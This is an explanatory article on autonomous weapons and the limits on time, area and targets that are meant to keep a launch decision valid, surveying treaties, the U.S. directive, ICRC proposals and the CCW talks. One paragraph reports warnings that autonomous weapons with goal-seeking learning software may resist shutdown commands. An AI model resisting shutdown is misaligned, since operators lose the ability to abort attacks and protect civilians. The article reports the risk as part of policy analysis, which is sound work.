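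Commanders may take more risks with a weapon that can abort. If they previously attacked only where the chance of civilians at the target was 2%, but now accept 10% because the software aborts in 80% of cases where civilians are present, the chance of hitting civilians is still 2%. The military has more opportunities to attack, but civilians near each target are no safer. This is one reason to support the ICRC's view that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

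### Waiting and looking again

Long endurance can also make a strike safer. If a bus is beside the target, a slow munition can circle and check again later, whereas a fast missile has only seconds to strike or divert. If buses stay for half an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, a bus that is there now has only about a 14% chance of still being there in an hour. A munition that checks again after that hour has new information about the target, although the launch decision is an hour older.

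A second look can also correct mistakes. If software mistook 5% of tractors for tanks and its errors on each look were independent, it would misidentify only 0.25% of tractors both times. In practice the same software is likely to repeat its error, so the munition should approach from another side or use a different sensor for the second look.

Waiting helps only if the weapon or an operator can detect that circumstances have changed. A Harpy can't detect refugees beside a radar, even if it stays in the air for another hour. A longer wait also allows more time for changes that no sensor can detect, such as a ceasefire. Waiting is therefore most useful when the danger is visible and temporary, or when an operator still has a link to the weapon and can use the time to find out more.

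Waiting also has military disadvantages. The target may drive away, or its defenders may shoot the munition down. When fuel runs low, the munition must either attack or give up. Kish and colleagues showed that a designer who cares only about hits would make it less selective at that point. Requiring it to give up unless the target is clear would preserve the benefit of having waited.

### Learning during the flight

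A weapon whose software kept learning after launch could adjust to conditions it had never seen, such as snow. However, the ICRC notes that most civilian applications stop training before deployment, because combining the two leads to more errors and failures. It mentions a chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon expressed extremist views.

Learning also requires feedback about mistakes, which a weapon rarely gets. A single-use munition destroys itself with its first strike. A drone with several missiles may detect an explosion, but not that it hit an ambulance. An enemy could also drive civilian-looking vehicles to the front for a few days to make a weapon learn the wrong thing.

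The greatest problem is that the commander assessed the software as it was at launch. If it changes during a four-hour flight, the tests and the legal review apply only to an earlier version. The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose use of force can change in this way after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and says states must review a weapon again if learning alters how it selects or attacks targets. Developers can avoid most of this problem by retraining the software between missions and testing it before the next launch.

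*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons may actively resist shutdown commands under some conditions. The ICRC had raised a similar possibility for software that learns by trial and error to pursue a goal, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. Operators of a weapon with such software might be unable to abort its mission even with a working link. The warning does not apply to every autonomous weapon, because some, such as a munition with a fixed list of radar frequencies, cannot learn to resist shutdown.

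### How the responses compare

Militaries can combine these measures. If an operator approves a target ten seconds before impact and a child then appears, an onboard check may still prevent the strike. But if jamming has cut the link and the military wants the weapon to attack anyway, only onboard checks remain, and they cannot detect a truce.

| Response | Changes it can catch | Changes it misses | If the enemy jams the link |
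|---|---|---|---|
| Live link with power to abort | Anything a person learns in time, including a ceasefire | Those that nobody notices or understands in time | The strike goes ahead, unless the weapon's programming stops it |
| Approval before each strike | Those the operator can see or has heard about | Those hidden from the image and unknown to the operator; errors approved in haste | No strike |
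| New approval when conditions differ | Those that cross a set limit or look unfamiliar | Those that look normal | Depends on the rule for unanswered requests |
| Onboard abort | Those the sensors detect, such as a child at the door | A ceasefire, a building's new use, people already inside | Still works |
| Waiting and looking again | Temporary ones that a later look can detect | Lasting ones that look the same | Works only as well as the onboard sensors |

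## What limits on time, area and targets exist or have been proposed?

A timer that shuts a munition down after 20 minutes leaves less time for circumstances to change. It can't detect a change, but it works without a radio link or a camera. Limits on where a weapon may search and what it may strike work similarly, because a person sets them before launch and nobody has to notice a change afterwards. States have applied limits of this kind to mines since 1907.

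### An hour at sea, 30 days on land

The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers naval mines that explode when a ship touches them, and also torpedoes. It sets these conditions:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

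A mine that drifts at two knots travels 3.7 kilometres in an hour, so the time limit for drifting mines also limits the area they can reach. The convention sets no fixed time limit for anchored mines, which stay where a navy laid them, but navies must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". Once nobody is watching the mines, navies must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. The convention also forbids laying mines off enemy coasts and ports for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping, though a navy can easily evade this rule by naming a second purpose.

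The torpedo rule is the most relevant to weapons that search for targets. It forbids torpedoes that can miss their chosen target and go on to hit something else. No treaty sets the same rule for missiles. The Exocets that sank the *Atlantic Conveyor* in 1982 probably lost one target and found another, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

On land, the main limits come from Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996. Its strictest figures apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

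Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked area that is monitored by military personnel and has a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and doesn't specify a number of days.

These limits shorten the period of danger, but the commander's original judgement can still become invalid during it. Even in a quiet area with one relevant change every 100 hours on average, the chance of at least one within 30 days is 99.9%. The standard also permits many failures when mines are used in large numbers. If the 118,000 mines that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War had only just met the standard, 11,800 would have failed to self-destruct within 30 days, and 118 would still have worked after 120 days.

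### Why most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines

In 1997, a year after adopting the protocol, states agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines altogether. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states thought the 1996 rules did too little about the mines' indiscriminate effects.

On its first day, a mine with a 30-day timer can no better distinguish a soldier from a child than a mine without one. The protocol still allowed long-lived mines behind fences, but fences protect civilians only as long as an army stays to guard and repair them. It also let states postpone the self-destruction requirements for up to nine years.

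States accepted limits on duration for anti-vehicle mines, which remained legal, but most rejected such limits as a solution for mines that a person sets off. The ICRC wants to divide autonomous weapons in the same way.

The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims. It also acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia.

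A further treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, bans most weapons that scatter small explosives. It exempts some with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The CBU-105, an American bomb that Work describes, exceeds that limit because it releases 40 small munitions that each search for an armoured vehicle. The United States has not joined this treaty either. A cap on submunitions limits how many wrong strikes can follow from one decision, though it does not make a wrong strike less likely.

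### The American rule

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has a rule about time and area for newer weapons but sets no numerical limits. Testing, training and doctrine must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing.

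Suppose a commander wants any enemy radar in a district destroyed before helicopters cross the district at 14:00. The munition must be able to stay inside the district and stop searching at 14:00. If it has a radio link, it may request more time; otherwise it must end the search.

The rule in the first version of the directive, from 2012, mentioned only a time frame, as Work quotes it. The 2023 version added the area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include weather. If a commander allowed a search only in clear air, a munition that encountered fog would have to stop or request instructions.

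The rule's weakness is that the commander's intentions set the limit. A nine-hour search complies if the commander intended nine hours. If refugees arrive at 10:00, the munition is still within its limits, and the rule does not require it to stop until 14:00.

The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt. A modified weapon needs new approval if its intended surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. For example, developers could not modify a munition approved for the desert and field it in cities without another review. This requirement does not address changes that happen while a weapon is in flight.

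The directive does not cover mines. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine fielded in 1979, which listened for submarines and released a torpedo at one it identified as hostile. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon and could wait far longer than any loitering munition, but the rule on time and area would not apply to it. Work considers its risk extremely low, because friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and the mine ignored surface ships.

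Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, although it accepted that the department was serious about having a policy.

The directive may have changed since then. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year so that it keeps pace with AI. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect American and allied forces if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what an update should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon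 met the deadline or kept the rule on time and area.

The department seems to want fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. This does not show how the new directive treats time limits, which also protect American troops.

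### Cook's test of time, geography and discernment

Adam Cook, a lawyer in the US Air Force, tried to turn meaningful human control into something a reviewer could assess. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes that lawyers and policymakers examine a weapon for three things before its development and again before its deployment:

- **Time:** how long can pass between the loss of direct human control and the last moment the weapon could strike?
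- **Geography:** how large is the area in which it could strike, and what kind of place is it?
- **Discernment:** how well does the weapon examine a target and its surroundings before it strikes?

Cook defines direct control as the ability to abort or divert the attack. He therefore measures time from the moment nobody can do either, which may be much later than launch. A munition that circles for six hours with a reliable link and then loses it for the last 20 seconds would count as outside direct control for only those 20 seconds.

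| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high above the ground | Tracks the one target the pilot designated |
| ACTUV, a planned submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably limited to the signatures of enemy submarines |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Practically unlimited | A few feet for one mine, a large area for a minefield | None |

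Cook ranks the missile far above the landmine, with the submarine hunter somewhere between them. He thinks landmines would probably fail unless an army used them only in areas without civilians and removed them when the war ended or civilians began to arrive. He cites Afghanistan, where he attributes more than 23,000 deaths since 1979 to mines that Soviet forces left behind.

His description of ACTUV as an armed submarine is speculative, since the programme produced an unarmed surface ship. But his suggestions for improving its score would apply to any long patrol. The submarine could surface regularly to check in with an operator, search a smaller area, or be limited to a narrower set of targets. With daily check-ins, a 90-day patrol would never go more than a day without operator control.

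Cook evaluates the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one can pass by doing well on the others. This makes the test flexible, but while good discernment can compensate for a long flight if the danger is a bus that the sensors would detect, it can't if the danger is a ceasefire, because even perfect sensors would find the same tank before and after it. A time limit would avoid this problem, since no score on another factor could outweigh it.

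He also concedes that the test leaves a large grey area for states to exploit, and he gives no weights for the factors. He answers that proportionality law is just as vague and that lawyers are used to balancing several factors. That is a fair defence of using the test in a government's internal legal reviews, but it is less reassuring for a treaty, because each state would be judging its own weapons.

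### Work's principles

Robert Work thinks Directive 3000.09 says too little about how a human decision to use a weapon connects with what the weapon does afterwards. In 2021 he proposed seven principles for using autonomous weapons in combat. Three concern responsibility: a human chain of command must guide every use, only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine.

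The other four bear more directly on the time gap:

- Whoever authorises an attack needs sufficient information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including any noncombatants there.
- Once a person has begun the attack, the weapon may finish it alone, but only within authorised limits, including "spatial, and temporal bounds".
- This meets the standard of human judgement as long as the strike follows directly from a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. Real-time supervision is optional.
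- Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon may be operating unlawfully or not as expected, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

These principles accept that time and area matter but set no specific limit on either. Work lists eight possible causes for investigators to consider, including faulty intelligence, poor training and enemy action. The list is open-ended, but it does not include a change in circumstances after launch. If refugees arrived two hours after launch, an investigator using the list might record the cause as "faulty intelligence", even though the intelligence had been correct.

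### The limits the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes a combination of limits, so that a commander has fewer possible strikes to judge in advance.

| Limit | Changes it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | A truck or building passes from military to civilian use | Civilians arrive beside a genuine tank or radar |
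| Duration | Anything that takes time to happen, including a ceasefire | Changes in the first minutes, or before launch |
| Area | The target or the weapon moves to a place the commander did not assess | Changes inside the area |
| Scale, including the number of strikes | None directly, but it caps the harm from an unnoticed change | The first wrong strike |
| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | Civilians nearby move into the weapon's path | An unexpected arrival from outside, or friendly troops |

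The ICRC also wants users to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time, as far as feasible. Where this isn't feasible, it wants the weapon to have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that stops it working once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". That wording closely follows the 1996 rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. A weapon should stop working in this way after a ceasefire, but a munition cannot detect that it no longer serves its purpose, so in practice engineers would have to guess when that will be and use a timer.

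Each limit can prevent some harm that the others would allow. In the dam failure example, the radar was military by nature and the area was free of civilians at launch, so the limits on targets and area would not have saved the evacuees. A three-hour limit on duration would have ended the search an hour before the strike.

The ICRC's limit on situations is much more definite than its limits on time and area, for which it proposes no number of hours or square kilometres. It is also the most controversial limit, because it would exclude most fighting in towns. It depends most on prediction, because an area can be free of civilians when a commander checks it and full of them two hours later. The condition is therefore most reliable where the sea, a fence or a long distance keeps people away.

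### Working out a time limit

The earlier model of change can be turned round to produce a time limit. If relevant changes happen at an average rate r per hour, the chance of at least one by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). A commander who accepts a chance of at most p needs

1 − e^(−rt) ≤ p.

Moving the terms gives e^(−rt) ≥ 1 − p, and taking logarithms gives the longest acceptable time:

t = −ln(1 − p) / r.

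With p = 1% and r = 0.1 per hour, t = 0.01005 / 0.1 = 0.1005 hours, or about six minutes. The rates in the following table are assumptions.

| Assumed rate of relevant changes | Limit if p = 1% | Limit if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per hour (open sea) | 10 hours | 51 hours |
| 0.01 per hour (quiet area) | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 0.1 per hour | 6 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 1 per hour (busy city) | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |

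The formula can also give the highest rate of change that a given search time allows. A Harpy munition that searches for two and a half hours stays within the 1% limit only if relevant changes happen less than once in about ten days. For a nine-hour search, they would have to happen less than once in about 37 days.

A time limit should run from the last reliable observation of the area, not from the launch. Under a six-minute limit, if a drone's pictures are four minutes old when the commander gives the order, only two minutes remain. If they are ten minutes old, the limit has already passed. A limit counted from launch would not have protected the school in Minab, where the information was more than ten years out of date.

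Safeguards lengthen the time a munition can acceptably fly. The earlier example had 0.1 relevant changes per hour but only 0.0125 wrong strikes per hour. If the commander applies the 1% limit to wrong strikes instead of relevant changes, the munition may fly for 48 minutes instead of six. This gives a military a reason to invest in better sensors and links, but also to overstate how well they work.

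The time limit also depends on the search area. If relevant changes are spread evenly over the ground at a rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour, a search area of 50 square kilometres has a rate of 0.1 per hour and a limit of six minutes, while one of 5 square kilometres has a limit of an hour. In both cases, the area multiplied by the time is about 5 square-kilometre-hours. A limit on duration alone would therefore allow a commander to take more risk by widening the search. The chance that a ceasefire has begun does not depend on the size of the area.

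Whoever uses the formula must choose p. A 1% chance may be too high when the likely mistake is a strike on a hospital, and needlessly low when it is a wasted munition in the desert. Because p applies to each launch separately, the total risk grows over a campaign. Keeping the total chance over 100 independent launches to 1% would limit each flight to less than four seconds, which would rule out the weapon.

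### Why one number does not suit both a city and the sea

If a treaty limited every search to six minutes, the chance of a relevant change during a search of that length would be nearly 10% in the busy city and about 0.01% on the open sea. The limit would be too long for the city, where it was needed most, and would prevent long searches at sea for almost no benefit. A ten-hour limit would be suitable at sea, but in the city a relevant change within that time would be practically certain.

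A treaty could instead fix p and let commanders estimate r for each place. This would be more accurate, but the military that wants to launch the weapon would also estimate the figure that determines whether the launch is allowed. Outsiders could not easily check the estimate, and r is hard to measure even for someone with no stake in the result. If r could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 per hour, the time limit could be anywhere from 12 minutes down to 3 minutes.

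Fixed time limits are easier to enforce than rules that rely on a commander's judgment. An inspector can test whether a mine stops working after 30 days, but not whether a commander's guess about refugees was honest. A possible compromise is to set a maximum time for each of a few categories, such as a few minutes on land near people and several hours far out at sea. The boundaries would be crude, and states would argue about them. The one-hour limit in the 1907 convention is also crude, since it is too long for a crowded strait and shorter than necessary in an empty ocean, but every navy can understand it.

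### What limits cost

Cook lists three situations where militaries gain most from weapons that act alone: when an attack happens too fast for people to respond, when too many missiles or drones arrive at once, and when communications are jammed, broken or too revealing to use. Limiting the duration of each engagement would reduce the benefit only slightly in the first two, because a ship's automatic gun fires at an incoming missile within seconds and a crew can supervise it between attacks. A time limit would reduce the benefit most in the third, because those communication problems are the reason for sending a munition to search a distant area without a link.

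The search munition in the earlier example flies at 100 kilometres per hour and covers 125 square kilometres in two and a half hours, but only 5 in six minutes. Under a six-minute limit, an army would need 25 munitions to cover the same area. If the search area were 50 kilometres away, the munition would take half an hour to get there, and the limit would expire on the way. If the limit began on arrival, the munition could search for the full six minutes, but the commander's information would be half an hour older by then.

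Enemy radar crews who knew the limit could also exploit it by switching off their sets for six minutes and then resuming work. If a munition may circle for hours, they have to stay silent that long, which benefits the attacker even if the munition never finds a target.

A weapon with a short time limit could operate for longer if its operator could renew permission over a communications link, but the link adds cost and an enemy can jam it.

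Work argues against requiring constant supervision. Under such a rule, a CBU-105 would need 40 operators, one for each of its small munitions, and each would have only seconds to decide. He fears that commanders would go back to unguided weapons instead. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets, so a return to anything like that would be disastrous for civilians. This is a strong argument against supervising every step, but it barely applies to a time limit, because the CBU-105's munitions strike within seconds of release. A time limit would mainly restrict weapons that search for a long time. Commanders would often replace these with guided missiles aimed at targets that someone had already found, and if nobody had found a target, they would not attack.

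Limits also have military benefits. A timer that reliably worked might have made American commanders more willing to scatter mines in the Gulf War.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2023, CCW members asked a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the group's Dutch chair developed a draft, known as the "rolling text", from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was unfinished but a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported this position.

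The group had already reached some agreement on time limits in its May 2023 report, which states adopted by consensus. The report says states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits cover most of the subjects on the ICRC's list. But "when necessary" leaves the decision to each state, and the report contains no figures. It also omits the ICRC's condition that civilians be absent, which is the condition most likely to stop a particular attack.

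Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, diplomats discussed two timetables for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, was more doubtful, asking in her headline whether the conference would be "another missed opportunity".

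The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the conference, according to the legal news service Jurist. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia objected on procedural grounds and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. It had said in an earlier paper, which it cited at the conference, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

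Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most of the governments taking part held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, though Jurist describes them as states that support an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The campaign has an interest in counting them all as supporters, but even so, opponents appear to be a minority.

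Besides legal clarity, the ICRC argues for binding rules because practices may become hard to reverse once many armies depend on these weapons. It points out that some of the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before anyone had used the weapon in battle. That comparison supports its case for the newest weapons more than for the whole category, because anti-radar munitions and mines have been in service for decades. The landmine ban, which came only after enormous harm, is a better guide for those older weapons.

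The two sides are closer on time limits than their positions on a treaty suggest. Under both the American directive, at least in its 2023 version, and the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous weapon should stop at some point if nobody can reach it. They differ on who chooses that point. Under the directive, it depends on the commander's intentions, while a treaty could set an outer limit that no commander may exceed. The United States could accept such a limit far more easily for weapons near towns than for weapons at sea.

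The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which had joined the UN secretary-general in 2023 in calling for rules by 2026, regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. Any opponent can block a binding protocol again in 2028 because the consensus rule still applies.

Supporters could also pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions without waiting for the largest military powers. Such a treaty could set strict limits on duration and area, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel, which makes the Harpy, might well stay out, as they did from both earlier treaties.
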